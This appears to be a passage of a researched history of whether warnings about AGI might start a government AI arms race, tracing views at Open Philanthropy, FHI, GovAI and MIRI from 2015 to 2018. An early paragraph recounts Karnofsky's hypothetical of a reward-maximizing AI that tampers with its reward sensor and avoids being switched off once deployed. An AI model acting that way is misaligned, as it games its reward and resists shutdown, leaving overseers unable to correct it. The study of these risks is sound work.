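Karnofsky mentioned racing once, while explaining how a powerful AI system might cause a catastrophe by accident. He wrote that if institutions ended up "racing" to deploy such systems, there would be a significant risk that they would not take enough precautions. He could have meant companies, universities or governments by "institutions". He did not write in the post that warnings about AI would start an arms race between states.

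His account of accidents explains why haste would matter. He described a system that learns by trying to maximize a numerical reward, like the program that the AI company DeepMind had trained to play Atari games. Inside a video game, the system can get more reward only by scoring more points. A more capable system with access to the outside world might find that it could alter the sensor that measures its reward, and then avoid being switched off for as long as possible. It might discover this only after it had passed its tests and been deployed. Brundage's objection to the race model is weakest for hidden faults like this.

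Open Philanthropy had come closer to the subject of rival states in 2015. Its page *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which has the same main title as Karnofsky's later post, discussed AI that might run a country's military strategy. If one nation expected another to develop such a system, that could upset international relations, including nuclear deterrence. Dario Amodei, by then one of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisors, suggested that this might be among the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI, and one of the hardest to do anything about.

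The danger Amodei described comes from governments' expectations about AI, even while it is still only a plan, and talk can change those expectations. But neither he nor Open Philanthropy drew a conclusion about whether to keep quiet. They complained that MIRI and FHI had paid too little attention to such cases, although Shulman and Armstrong had written about much the same danger in 2011. Open Philanthropy's questions for further work included what policy research or advocacy could do about AI as a weapon, and whether funders could borrow methods from nuclear weapons policy.

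### Paying people to discuss misuse

Karnofsky wanted more people to think about the misuse of AI by authoritarians, terrorists or others seeking power. He hoped that institutions with policy expertise would work through scenarios and consider how governments, companies and researchers should react in each. They could begin with nearer-term problems, such as surveillance and drones.

He hesitated to fund this work because of the incentives it would create. People whose job is to study misuse benefit when misuse looks important, so they would have reason to attract as much attention to it as possible. Even honest experts on a neglected danger want others to stop neglecting it, so funding more of them would create more people with a reason to talk to journalists.

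In 2015, Open Philanthropy had been less worried about this. It guessed that its support would more likely reduce the risk of bad regulation than increase it. It thought careful study of the options would make needless rules less likely, and might improve any regulation that was coming anyway. Technical research might also make officials see less need to step in, if computer scientists seemed to be dealing with the problem.

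Karnofsky still supported funding public policy analysis in 2016, and the main reason he gave was that the subject was already attracting attention. He thought some of this attention was exaggerated, and that premature regulation or intervention by government agencies was "already a live risk." To use invented numbers, suppose that funding analysts adds three percentage points to the chance of bad regulation by drawing attention, and that their better arguments then reduce the total by a fifth. If the chance was originally 5 percent, it rises to 6.4 percent, and the funder should not make the grant. But an original chance of 30 percent falls to 26.4 percent, so the grant does good.

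He was willing to support such analysis even if it amounted to arguing against regulation for the foreseeable future. This is in tension with his wish for credible analysis, because a funder that already thinks regulation is premature may pick analysts who agree, and officials would then have reason to discount their work.

The proposal would have alarmed anyone who believed that talk of AGI would start a government arms race. Public studies of how governments should respond to transformative AI would give every defense ministry a reason to think about it, and would presumably explain why it mattered so much. Karnofsky's willingness to pay for them suggests that in 2016 he either did not share this belief or thought the benefits were greater than the risk.

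### Dewey on influential actors

Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, put much more weight on conflict between governments. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk to effective altruists, Dewey (2017) distinguished misalignment risks, which come from AI systems that do not reliably do what their operators want, from strategic risks, which come from how the world's most influential actors respond to the prospect of transformative AI. He began with the strategic risks because he thought effective altruists had emphasized them less.

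Dewey showed a graph of energy use during the Industrial Revolution, in which wood and other traditional fuels shrink to a small share of the total as new sources grow. He expected AI to become a similarly large part of how people influence the world, which could greatly shift the balance of power among countries and among industries. As influential actors start to notice this, he said, there seemed to be a strong chance of "preemptive conflict", and there could be "arms races or development races between governments or between companies".

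This comes close to the ignition claim. Dewey thought that governments did not yet understand what AI could do, and that a race might start once they did. But he did not say that people like himself might bring about that understanding. When someone later asked about jobs, he wondered whether self-driving trucks or autonomous weapons would make governments react dramatically to AI in the short term, which suggests that he had other causes in mind. If products like these draw governments' attention to AI, philanthropists can do little to prevent it by staying quiet.

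Another questioner asked how Open Philanthropy's work would help avoid an arms race. Dewey said he did not want to sound too confident, but that people should not have to improvise their strategies "in a panic at the last minute". Experts who had studied the problem for years could offer detailed plans to help rival groups cooperate where their interests overlapped. Tomasik had made a similar argument about governments that discover AGI too late. Dewey thought the experts might also work out which groups would use AI more responsibly. That could make a race worse if a government learned that American strategists had ranked it among the irresponsible ones.

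He doubted that Open Philanthropy could slow AI down instead, because there was too much money and pressure behind it. He was also not sure that slowing it would help, since much safety research needs fairly capable systems to work on.

The difficulty was finding experts in AI strategy. Computer science departments already had people with the right skills to work on misalignment. An AI strategist would need to know about geopolitics, machine learning and the history of technology, and Dewey knew of no academic field that trained people in all three. His "frank summary" was that Open Philanthropy was not sure how to build the field. It was funding FHI and making a few experimental grants. It was also "interacting a lot with government groups", think tanks and companies, partly to see who would be good at the work.

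### Reading the two together

Karnofsky believed that warnings attract attention and that officials may respond badly. Dewey believed that governments may start to race once they notice what AI could do. These two beliefs together make up the ignition claim. The two men were colleagues and may well have connected the beliefs in private, but neither did so in the post or the talk.

Amodei's point about deterrence shows that people at Open Philanthropy were thinking about rival states before Karnofsky wrote his post, so the difference between 2016 and 2017 should not be read as a change of mind. Karnofsky and Dewey were also answering different questions. Karnofsky was explaining how a funder might do harm, and when he considered the harm that talk could do, he thought of journalists, regulators and offended researchers. Dewey was listing what might go wrong in the world, including arms races,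 which he wanted more people to study.

Open Philanthropy's silence in print is weaker evidence than it would be for most organizations, because a funder that feared starting a race would have had good reason not to say so in a public post. Karnofsky's staff had spent part of the previous months on a communications strategy for the subject, and he said that he could not publish everything behind his view of when transformative AI might arrive. But Open Philanthropy had already published Amodei's concern, and Dewey spoke publicly about arms races, so if there was a policy of keeping the topic quiet, two of the people closest to the work did not follow it.

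### What the money went to

Open Philanthropy's grants leaned toward technical work over policy, but Dewey's trouble in finding strategists is enough to explain this without a preference for staying away from policy. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* reports about $11 million for AI risk in 2016, including $5.56 million to start a center for AI safety at Berkeley, $2.4 million to a machine-learning institute in Montreal, about $2 million to FHI, which also worked on strategy, and $500,000 to MIRI. His *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* puts the next year's total at about $40 million. OpenAI received $30 million and three technical safety grants took another $6.5 million, which left about $3.5 million for everything else.

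The same annual reviews show Open Philanthropy growing more concerned about its public communications. In 2017 it hired a communications officer and began checking everything for problems before publishing it. The checks covered its work on prisons and chicken farms as well as AI, so they probably reflect the ordinary caution of a foundation that had started giving away more than $100 million a year.

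Open Philanthropy did see a case for keeping some technical results secret. OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company, had said at its founding that it wanted to distribute AI widely. Open Philanthropy (2017) objected to this when it explained its grant to OpenAI, saying that institutions might need to keep some major breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents. MIRI had raised the same worry in 2013. The grant gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board, where he planned to argue for "intensive analysis" of future policy challenges. Open Philanthropy expected to publish more about those challenges.

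One small grant is hard to reconcile with a fear of telling governments about AI. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $260,000 to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to support Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. Danzig was to finish a manuscript on the dangers of advanced technology, including AI, hold a workshop, and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Open Philanthropy agreed with him that the national security community should spend more time on emerging risks and accidents with sophisticated technology.

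The fear was that officials like these would respond to talk of AGI by starting an arms race. Open Philanthropy chose a speaker they would trust, and he spoke about losing control of one's own technology, the part of the warning that an official focused on a race would be most likely to miss. He also covered biological and computer security, so AI was only one of his topics. The grant therefore does not show that Open Philanthropy thought every briefing would be safe. It later renewed the grant with another $400,352, partly to take the same message to national security leaders in other countries.

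Karnofsky himself was willing to mention the military stakes in public. In December 2017 he told an audience in San Francisco that it would be "really bad" if North Korea were the first to develop AI that could do science at a superhuman level, because of the possible military consequences. Such a warning gives a government a rival to beat. He had opened the session by saying that anyone could take a remark off the record, then or afterwards, but the remark about North Korea stayed in the transcript that GiveWell (2018) published the following month.

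## 2016–2018: FHI's governance research while governments announce AI ambitions

Dewey knew of few experts on AI strategy in 2017, but FHI was already bringing some together. The group there that became GovAI soon had almost a dozen people working on how governments, companies and the public might handle advanced AI. Allan Dafoe, a Yale political scientist who had studied the causes of war, directed it.

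In the interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe explained how he came to the subject. He had long been interested in AI, but used to tell friends not to worry yet because machines still played the board game Go worse than people did. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players. Dafoe had planned to wait for tenure before working on AI, but now decided he couldn't wait and contacted Bostrom.

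Governments began to announce plans for AI during the same years. If talk of AGI could start a race between states, FHI took some risk by publishing papers about AI races just as officials were becoming interested in AI.

### How shared research shrinks a lead

Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had defended its plan to distribute AI widely by arguing that the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could dominate the rest. In 2017, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* examined whether sharing code and research would be good for the world.

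He agreed that openness would make it harder for one group to monopolize the benefits of AI. His main worry was the last stage of a race to superintelligence. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front. Suppose engineers can finish some of the safety work only once the rest of the AI is running, and that this takes six months. A developer with a one-year lead can do the work and still come first, but one with a one-month lead cannot. The more competitors there are close behind, the more likely one of them is to skip the work. The same applies to safety measures that hurt performance, such as when a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

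Dafoe's *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of slides for machine-learning researchers, listed several opinions about how hard the safety work would be. One was that it is "not a hard problem if we have two years once we have the system" and almost impossible otherwise. If that is right, few things matter more than how long a lead the first developer has over its rivals.

The race model that Bostrom had developed with Armstrong and Shulman gives a rough idea of the effect. Openness narrows the range of teams' capabilities (*μ*) and increases the number of teams at the front (*n*). When enmity is at its maximum and nobody knows any team's capability, two teams with *μ* = 1 face a 50 percent chance of disaster. If *μ* is halved, the chance rises to 75 percent with two teams and 90 percent with five.

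All this assumes that close races are more dangerous than lopsided ones. Dafoe's research agenda *AI Governance* (2018) asked whether that conclusion is robust, and pointed to a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which a race is most intense when the competitors are far apart.

Bostrom's argument is about sharing technical work, but someone can warn about AGI without revealing any code. Openness about capabilities is closer to such a warning, because it means telling people what AI can already do and when its developers expect further advances. Bostrom thought this might make nationalization more likely, since a government could see "exactly when and where it would need to intervene". Publishing algorithms and code might have the opposite effect, because one government cannot easily take over work under way in many countries. A laboratory that fears a takeover should therefore publish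 its algorithms and hide its progress, while one that fears a close race should keep its algorithms secret.

Openness about capabilities could also make a race worse, since teams in the race model take more risks on average when they know how capable their rivals are. But openness would help societies prepare, and could direct money to safety research when the danger was greatest. Bostrom tentatively judged that it would be good for the politics of AI if a wide range of actors had more foresight. Those actors presumably include governments, so his view counts against withholding information from them.

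He also noted that some developers might inform only the audiences they considered constructive. His example was technocrats who prefer to deal with scientific and political elites because they think public debate in Europe held back genetically modified crops. Someone who believed that talk of AGI would start a government arms race would have worried most about developers informing the political elites.

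Bostrom favored partial openness. He wanted developers to be open about their goals and governance, and to share safety techniques and let outsiders help with safety as long as this did not reveal too much else. He was less concerned about code released long before AGI, which would have spread anyway by the time it mattered. A laboratory could start open and close later, but then its early openness would not guarantee that it would eventually share the benefits.

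### What states would need to do

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn asked in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018) what governments should aim for if superintelligence was on its way. Carrick Flynn, a colleague at FHI, also advised people on careers in AI policy. The first version of the paper dates from 2016. The three asked how the prospect of superintelligence should change a person's priorities, whatever their political outlook. They called this a "vector field" approach because it gives a direction of change from every starting point.

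Besides the racing claim, they suggested that a superintelligence might invent cheap weapons that could destroy humanity. Containing these could take more surveillance and restraint than countries have ever agreed to. Treaties usually take years or decades to negotiate, while the transition to superintelligence might be much faster.

To deal with this, Bostrom and colleagues proposed an aim called conditional stabilization. If the world would otherwise suffer a catastrophe because countries failed to cooperate, someone should take drastic measures in time to prevent it. These might include a single world authority, intensive global surveillance or strict suppression of dangerous knowledge. Ways to prepare include improving existing international institutions and preferring paths that "empower some actor with a decisive strategic advantage", which that actor could use to stabilize the world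 if necessary.

A government that read this might well decide that it should be that actor. Officials who wanted to win a race could then describe winning as a service to humanity, and so could officials in a rival country. The proposal makes sense for an impartial adviser to the whole world, but no such adviser would be making the decision.

Other aims in the paper would make racing less attractive. Bostrom and colleagues repeated the case from *Superintelligence* for agreeing to share the benefits before anyone knows who will win. They added that sharing could cost the winner very little, since a sufficiently rich state might be able to give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life for 0.1 percent of its output. In the race model, a promise to share lowers enmity because losing to a rival becomes less bad. As with Bostrom's common good principle, though, such a promise is hard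 to make believable.

Several of the paper's aims also require well-informed governments. Bostrom and colleagues thought leaders who understood the technology would probably do better than those who had to choose between experts they could not understand. Governments might need to make constitutional changes and global arrangements far faster than usual. This fits Tomasik's argument that governments do better if they start thinking about AGI early.

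### Racing as a research topic

Dafoe finished the first draft of his agenda in July 2017 and released version 1.0 on August 27, 2018. He thanked many of the people who had shaped the earlier debate, among them Shulman, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky, Dewey and Richard Danzig. The agenda divides the field into three clusters, which Dafoe compared to parts of the job of building a city:

- The technical landscape covers what AI could do, how soon, and how hard it is to make safe. For a city, this would be the price and strength of steel.
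- AI politics covers how companies, governments, publics and researchers pursue their interests, much as developers, residents and businesses compete over a city.
- Ideal governance covers what everyone would build if they could cooperate, like a city's master plan.

Dafoe defined transformative AI more broadly than Karnofsky had, as advanced AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. This includes systems well short of AGI. In an interview, Dafoe said that even the AI of 2017, with more data and sensors, might reveal the location of most submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Countries rely on these submarines to strike back after an attack. A government could therefore want to lead in transformative AI without expecting AGI.

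In the agenda, Dafoe posed both the seizure claim and the racing claim as questions. He asked under what circumstances states would treat AI research as a matter of national security, what legal tools they could use to control companies, and how companies could respond. He also asked what difference it would make if a state led the race or closely supported the leader. He did not assume that a takeover would be bad, and wrote that if close races are the most dangerous kind, it might be better for the leaders to stop their capabilities from spreading.

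On racing he was less neutral. He took the racing claim seriously and called it "imperative" to look for ways to avoid a race or end one that had begun. Countries could start with informal norms and move on to treaties and permanent institutions. He described four kinds of international agency, from the weakest to the strongest:

- An agency that sets safety standards, which he thought was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing.
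- An agency that also checks whether countries comply and authorizes sanctions if they don't, like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency.
- An agency powerful enough to enforce the rules itself.
- An agency that develops AI itself and has a monopoly on it, modeled on the Atomic Development Authority behind the Baruch Plan.

Dafoe also listed conditions that make cooperation more likely, but AI met few of them well. Countries would struggle to agree on terms and verify compliance. Cheating would be tempting and could badly harm the countries that complied. He was more hopeful about trust, because relations between China and the West were more cooperative than those in other arms races. This was a weak basis for hope even then, since he mentions President Trump's trade war with China in the same agenda.

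His other reason for hope was that countries might come to see that unrestricted racing could destroy them and that cooperation would bring enormous benefits. Somebody would have to tell them this, and the agenda includes the question of how to communicate the dangers of a race. That question is hard to reconcile with a belief that governments should hear as little as possible.

### When talk itself is the danger

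The agenda nevertheless comes close to the claim that warnings about AGI would start a government race. Dafoe wrote that "even the mere perception by governments and publics" of AI's military or economic potential could put governments in charge of AI and give rise to "a massively funded AI race". On this view, a race could start without a working AGI, or even good evidence that one is possible. Dafoe did not say in this passage whether warnings or something else would create that perception.

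Later in the agenda, Dafoe asked what events "could spark or escalate a race", and gave as examples "Sputnik moments" for the public and an "Einstein-Szilard letter" for leaders. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had each used the letter to make a different point, about how hard it is to make officials listen. Dafoe's footnote cites Katja Grace's report on Szilard for MIRI, which calls him a case study in reducing risk. Both descriptions fit, since the letter was meant to reduce a risk but also helped start a weapons program. A researcher's warning to a president about AGI could also have both effects.

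If AI follows the pattern of Sputnik, however, discretion toward officials would do little to prevent a race. American intelligence agencies knew about Soviet progress before the satellite went up in 1957. The Eisenhower administration did not want a space race and tried to persuade the public that Sputnik was unimportant. Within months, public alarm had changed American technology policy anyway and led to the creation of ARPA, the defense research agency now called DARPA. The well-informed officials were the ones who wanted restraint, and a visible achievement had more influence on policy than anything they had read.

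Dafoe was more direct in the interview. When Wiblin asked whether "arms race" was the right way to think about AI, he answered that some of the talk was only a colorful metaphor for companies competing over talent. He added that people should be careful when discussing an arms race between countries, because "the mere talking about it can increase the probability that it takes place".

His reason was that a race can begin merely because each side believes the other thinks it has begun. Suppose that neither of two countries thinks AI has much military value. A crash program costs 2 units, and being the only country without one means a loss of 10, because the rival might be right about AI or might start taking more risks. A country should then start a program if it thinks its rival is more than 20 percent likely to have one. If a careless remark raises its estimate from 10 to 30 percent, it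 will start a program, and the rival will then have a good reason to do the same, even though neither has learned anything new about AI.

Dafoe's example was Vladimir Putin, who said in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. News organizations worldwide repeated the line, and serious national security thinkers paid attention to it. But according to Dafoe, Putin seems to have been speaking off the cuff on a television program, while giving schoolchildren feedback on their science projects. The remark did not come from a military report or official policy, and Putin also said Russia would share its AI with the world, because a race would be dangerous. Wiblin added that a government with a secret plan to win the race would probably not announce it at a school event.

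Putin did not mention AGI, and nothing in Dafoe's account connects the remark to warnings from people who worked on AI risk. Musk, one of the best known of those people, did help to spread it. Three days after the remark, he wrote on Twitter that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war, and that governments would take AI from companies at gunpoint if necessary. Musk had an audience of millions, so anyone who thought such talk was dangerous had more reason to worry about his posts than about a research agenda from Oxford.

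Dafoe recommended better wording rather than silence. As an example, he quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who had warned in January 2017 of a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers would cut corners on safety. Hassabis added that coordination would be hard when it involved national governments. Dafoe thought this described the problem without frightening anyone's national security community. The difference is mostly tone, since an official who reads Hassabis also learns that governments may end up racing. Dafoe was also willing to raise the subject with security experts. He spoke at Stanford's center for international security in January 2018, and *Governing the AI Revolution* (Dafoe 2018) asks in its abstract how countries can overcome dangers such as "an international arms race".

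*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, made the academic argument closest to the ignition claim. They observed that people increasingly described AI development as a race for strategic advantage, sometimes in a military context, and argued that this language can help start a race that was not happening. They also warned of two separate dangers. A real race encourages developers to cut corners on safety and governance and makes conflict more likely. Winning one could leave a single group with far too much power, even if nobody has an accident. The paper shared the best paper award at a new conference on AI and ethics, and Dafoe's agenda cites it on the harm that race language does.

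Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh objected to calling AI a race, and looked for other descriptions that would encourage collaboration. Under the ignition claim, the danger is the information itself, however it is worded. A researcher could follow Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice and still brief a defense ministry about AGI as a shared danger. Someone who held the ignition claim would reply that the ministry will think of racing on its own.

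They also acknowledged that the language reflected real changes. Companies were competing for a small number of talented researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. Better language can have only a limited effect when the competition is already real. Hanson had made a similar point about self-fulfilling wars while arguing with other bloggers in 2008, but by 2018 heads of state were among the people using the language.

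The argument has continued since 2018. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a set of Cambridge essays that also warn that talk of a race can be self-fulfilling. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on work that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, puts much of the blame on technology companies, which have promoted the idea of a race with China in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The companies had an obvious motive, because a government that believes it is in a race is less likely to regulate them.

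### What governments announced

The Obama administration published three reports on AI in late 2016. The first, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, is an unusually good test of the claim that talk of AGI would start a government arms race, because the White House had already heard the warnings about AGI. It had asked the public for comments that summer, and MIRI sent some in. The report describes the idea of an intelligence explosion and the fear that people could lose control of superintelligent machines. It agrees with experts who thought general AI was at least decades away, and concludes that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy because the government should do much the same things whether or not the concerns are justified.

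These officials had read about the power and the danger of superintelligence, and they responded with neither a crash program nor a ban. They might have reacted differently if they had thought superintelligence was only five years away. The other two reports dealt with ordinary AI. One covered jobs and the economy. The other was a plan for federal research, which noted that China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers on deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI.

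Worry about China grew in Washington over the next few months. On a slide about national strategies, Dafoe showed a February 2017 draft report on Chinese investment in American technology companies by Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh, who were working for the Pentagon. The report, whose title calls China "a strategic competitor", could alarm an official who had no opinion about superintelligence.

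Jason Matheny is the clearest link between FHI and a government study. He had worked at FHI before he joined IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, which he directed from 2015. In July 2017 Harvard's Belfer Center published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a study that Greg Allen and Taniel Chan had prepared for him. They compared AI's potential importance for national security to that of nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology. Most of their analysis concerned existing and foreseeable systems, such as software that examines satellite images, and did not depend on AGI.

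Matheny, who had asked for the advice on AI and security, knew the arguments about AI risk very well. Allen and Chan wanted the United States to keep its technological lead, which might encourage a race, but they also wanted it to reduce the risk of catastrophe. They recommended more research on AI safety and a study of which uses of AI the United States should try to restrict by treaty. According to the ignition claim, officials will notice the power of AI and overlook the danger. Matheny was less likely to do so because he had already spent years thinking about the danger, so his case is weak evidence of what a general would do with the same information.

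China's State Council released its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in the same month. The goal was to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The plan covers research, education, manufacturing, public services and defense. It is an industrial policy for ordinary AI and does not include AGI among its targets. According to the plan, the major developed countries already treated AI as a strategy for improving their competitiveness and security. The Chinese government was thus reacting partly to other governments' announcements, much as Dafoe feared, though those announcements were about ordinary AI.

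AlphaGo also seems to have mattered. Two professors who advised the Chinese government on AI told *The New York Times* that its victory over the South Korean champion Lee Sedol had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. Dafoe called AlphaGo the closest thing so far to a Sputnik moment, mostly for people in countries where Go is widely admired. Chinese officials may also have known the arguments about superintelligence, since Bostrom's book had been available in Chinese since 2015, but a victory that millions of people watched is a simpler explanation for their interest. AlphaGo was built by DeepMind, whose head, Hassabis, had warned governments and developers about racing. People who worried about AI risk may have done more to attract China's attention by building impressive systems than by warning about future ones.

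Someone who believed that talk of AGI would start an arms race could accept all this and find it more worrying, since governments that already saw ordinary AI as a contest would be quicker to act on news that a much more powerful kind was coming. But those governments were also building up the staff and expertise to work that out for themselves, so researchers could keep less from them by staying quiet.

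In August 2018 Congress used the annual defense law to create the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission was to consider how the United States could advance AI and machine learning to meet its security and defense needs, including how to stay competitive with other countries. The law was about ordinary AI. It took effect two weeks before Dafoe released version 1.0 of his agenda, so that version cannot have prompted it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Matheny was one of its 15 members. Matheny's appointment gave someone from the AI risk community a say in the commission's recommendations, but only after Congress had decided that the country needed a commission.

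## 2017–2021: How far people held back from government

By 2017 governments were announcing plans for AI, and people who had spent years thinking about AGI had to decide what to tell them. No organization in the community published a rule against discussing AGI with officials. The evidence for an unwritten rule comes from career advice, a few remarks about privately circulated documents, and things people said years later. Discretion leaves few traces even when everyone practices it, so the thin record does not prove that there was no such habit, but any detailed description of it is partly guesswork.

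Fear of starting a race was one reason for caution in the advice from the time, but not knowing which policies would help was a more prominent one.

### Waiting for a strategy

The fullest statement of the view that people should hold back is Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), a post for effective altruists who wanted to work on AI policy. Flynn had been FHI's main recruiter for over a year and managed its AI strategy program. He reported "a wide consensus in the community" that, apart from a few safe recommendations, it was important not to act or propose concrete policies prematurely.

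Flynn's main reason was that he did not think anyone yet knew enough to say, for example, whether governments should set up a national AI laboratory, spend more on AI research, or make developers strictly liable for accidents. He also expected early choices to be hard to reverse, because people who have just lobbied for a law will struggle to get the opposite passed, and he added that "it is much easier to start an arms race than to stop it."

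In that sentence, Flynn used the arms race as one example of a mistake that is hard to undo. He did not say there that telling officials about AGI would cause an arms race, and a badly chosen policy could also cause one. He came closer to that claim in an endnote, where he wrote that he had heard thoughtful people make at least minimally plausible arguments that drawing wide attention to the problems of AI might be bad. The same list included arguments against openness and competition law, and for invasive surveillance and weaker computer security. Flynn said people had offered all of these arguments tentatively and nobody held them strongly.

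Flynn also named information, attention and reputation hazards among the subjects that needed research, along with arms races and how to mitigate them. So people at FHI were familiar with the idea that publicity could do harm, but he treated it as an open question.

Flynn thought people could already advise governments to fund safety research, commit to Bostrom's common good principle, and avoid arms races. Giving the last piece of advice requires mentioning that a race is possible. He suggested more tentatively that governments run joint research projects in neutral countries. Brundage, who commented on a draft, worried that big new projects might leak information and make AI more political. He suggested that governments could instead subsidize existing developers who agreed to inspections.

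Flynn urged readers to seek influential jobs, especially in the US federal government, so that many people could act quickly once the strategy was clear. This advice suggests a wish to choose when officials started thinking about AGI, and to have people in place who understood its danger as well as its power, rather than to keep officials from ever thinking about it.

Dafoe, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser also commented on drafts. Flynn recorded reviewers' disagreements with him in endnotes, and none of those disagreements is about the consensus itself, which makes his report of it more believable. Still, he warned that the reviewers did not necessarily endorse anything he wrote. He later marked the post as no longer endorsed, without saying what he had changed his mind about.

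### Objections from readers

One of Flynn's readers, who claimed an inside view of Washington, questioned the consensus that same month. This reader thought many AI policy questions would never have certain answers, so people who waited for clarity might wait too long. Meanwhile, less careful people would make proposals, gain influence and be the ones officials consulted next time. The reader wrote that Washington had paid little attention to AlphaGo but had definitely noticed Putin's remark about ruling the world, and that think tanks were hiring.

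The disagreement is partly about what happens when careful people say nothing. Suppose that a good policy has a value of 1 and a bad one has a value of −2, because bad policies are hard to reverse. If AI strategists are right 60 percent of the time, their proposals are worth −0.2 on average, and no policy would be better. But if they stay silent and the decision falls to people who are right only 40 percent of the time, the average is −0.8, so the strategists should speak.

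The same reader argued that acting early lets people learn from mistakes while they are still minor and reversible. Public proposals also attract critics, who help think them through. The reader conceded that people cannot always tell in advance which mistakes are reversible, and did not call for immediate action. An arms race is the hardest case for this argument, since Flynn argued that a race cannot easily be reversed.

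However, the reader also included a counterargument to the fear of a race. First impressions last, so it would probably be good if policymakers first heard about AI as a safety problem rather than as a source of military advantage. This argument assumes that officials would soon hear about AI anyway, in which case researchers who kept quiet were leaving people who cared less about safety to introduce the subject.

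Other readers made related objections to Flynn's post. One doubted that research would ever make the goals clear enough, thought that the chance to influence policy in some areas might last only one to five years, and preferred to try things and collect feedback. Another, who had experience of the medical establishment, thought that if ten clever effective altruists theorized about it, they would come up with nonsense that someone with years in the field could refute within minutes. Governments are also complicated organizations, so this reader suggested that people might do better to spend the waiting time working inside them on less important issues.

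A third reader accepted that races are easier to start than to stop but drew the opposite conclusion. This reader argued that studying early projects between governments should be a high priority because they are one of the few tools that might prevent an international race.

### Advice about talking up strategic advantage

Flynn recommended *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which Brundage, by then a researcher at FHI, had written for the careers organization 80,000 Hours. In it, Brundage warned that people working on long-term AI policy could accidentally do more harm than good. For example, they could make an arms race more likely by promoting the idea that machine intelligence gives a strategic advantage over rivals, "without sufficiently discussing the importance of cooperation," or they could discredit the field with poor or sensational analysis. 80,000 Hours added material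 to the guide in later years, so some of its wording may be newer than 2017.

Brundage's first example, in a public guide for newcomers, is the fear that talk of AGI would start an arms race. He objected only to describing the advantage of AGI without the case for cooperation, and he advised readers to be cautious and discuss their plans in detail with experts. Tomasik had done much the same in 2013, consulting people privately before posting his essay. This advice would slow a newcomer down, but it would let an experienced person brief a ministry about AGI as long as the briefing covered cooperation properly.

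Brundage also advised most people with research experience to do research before advocacy. His reason, like Flynn's, was that there were few good proposals to advocate, and he expected it to be years before carrying out long-term AI policy became especially important. He estimated that less than 10 percent of work on AI policy dealt with highly capable future systems. He thought advocacy might become critical in time.

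Yet in the guide, Brundage suggested jobs at the White House, Congress, the National Security Council, the Pentagon's policy office, DARPA and IARPA, and he regretted that so few national security experts worked on AI policy. He is unlikely to have wanted defense officials to remain oblivious, since he was sending idealistic graduates to these places. He may have hoped the graduates would make the officials more careful.

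### Documents that stayed private

Brundage told readers to talk to people in the field because much of the analysis of AI policy was not yet published. A newcomer who read everything in print about AGI and governments could therefore still miss much of what the specialists thought.

The little that is known about the unpublished work comes mostly from one online discussion, in which a participant relayed an unnamed source's account. According to the source, people were discussing AGI strategy and policy in private and often had not finished turning their notes into a paper, but they withheld some of the material because they worried about information hazards and the unilateralist's curse.

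This account is secondhand, and "information hazard" could cover a technical idea, a gap in a laboratory's security or a claim about what AGI would do for a country's military. It is unclear from the account which kind of information people were hiding, so it is stronger evidence that private discussions took place than that people had any particular motive.

The participant later got to read a small sample of the documents. In all of them, the writers seemed to assume that developers could build a safe and competitive AGI with a reasonable amount of safety work, and that the main problem was stopping some developers from gaining a lead by doing less of it. This is the racing claim, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had published as a mathematical model in 2013. If the sample was typical, the private documents contained fewer dangerous secrets about races than an outsider might imagine.

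The participant was struck by a disagreement that secrecy had helped to hide. Some technical researchers had begun to suspect that no feasible amount of safety work would be enough, in which case the world might have to stop or slow the development of AI. That would require a much more ambitious international agreement than one against cutting corners, and governance researchers did not seem to be planning for it. The participant proposed a private forum where researchers could voice their doubts more frankly, which would have helped the two groups talk to each other but not to anyone else.

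Later recollections are even less specific. In one online discussion, someone said the community had more or less been hoping that politicians and the public would leave AI to the experts. That remark describes a general attitude that sounds more like distrust of politicians than fear of an arms race.

### MIRI stops publishing most of its research

In November 2018 MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of the organization's results would be "nondisclosed-by-default". They would stay inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit.

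The policy covered technical research, and the reasons Soares gave have nothing to do with governments. MIRI was trying to become less confused about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Soares could not predict whether success would also help people build more powerful AI. He thought MIRI should spread its ideas widely if they were like interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a computer's calculations and makes the results more trustworthy without making the computer faster. But the ideas might instead be like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning although nobody developed it for that purpose. In that case, publishing them might speed up AGI.

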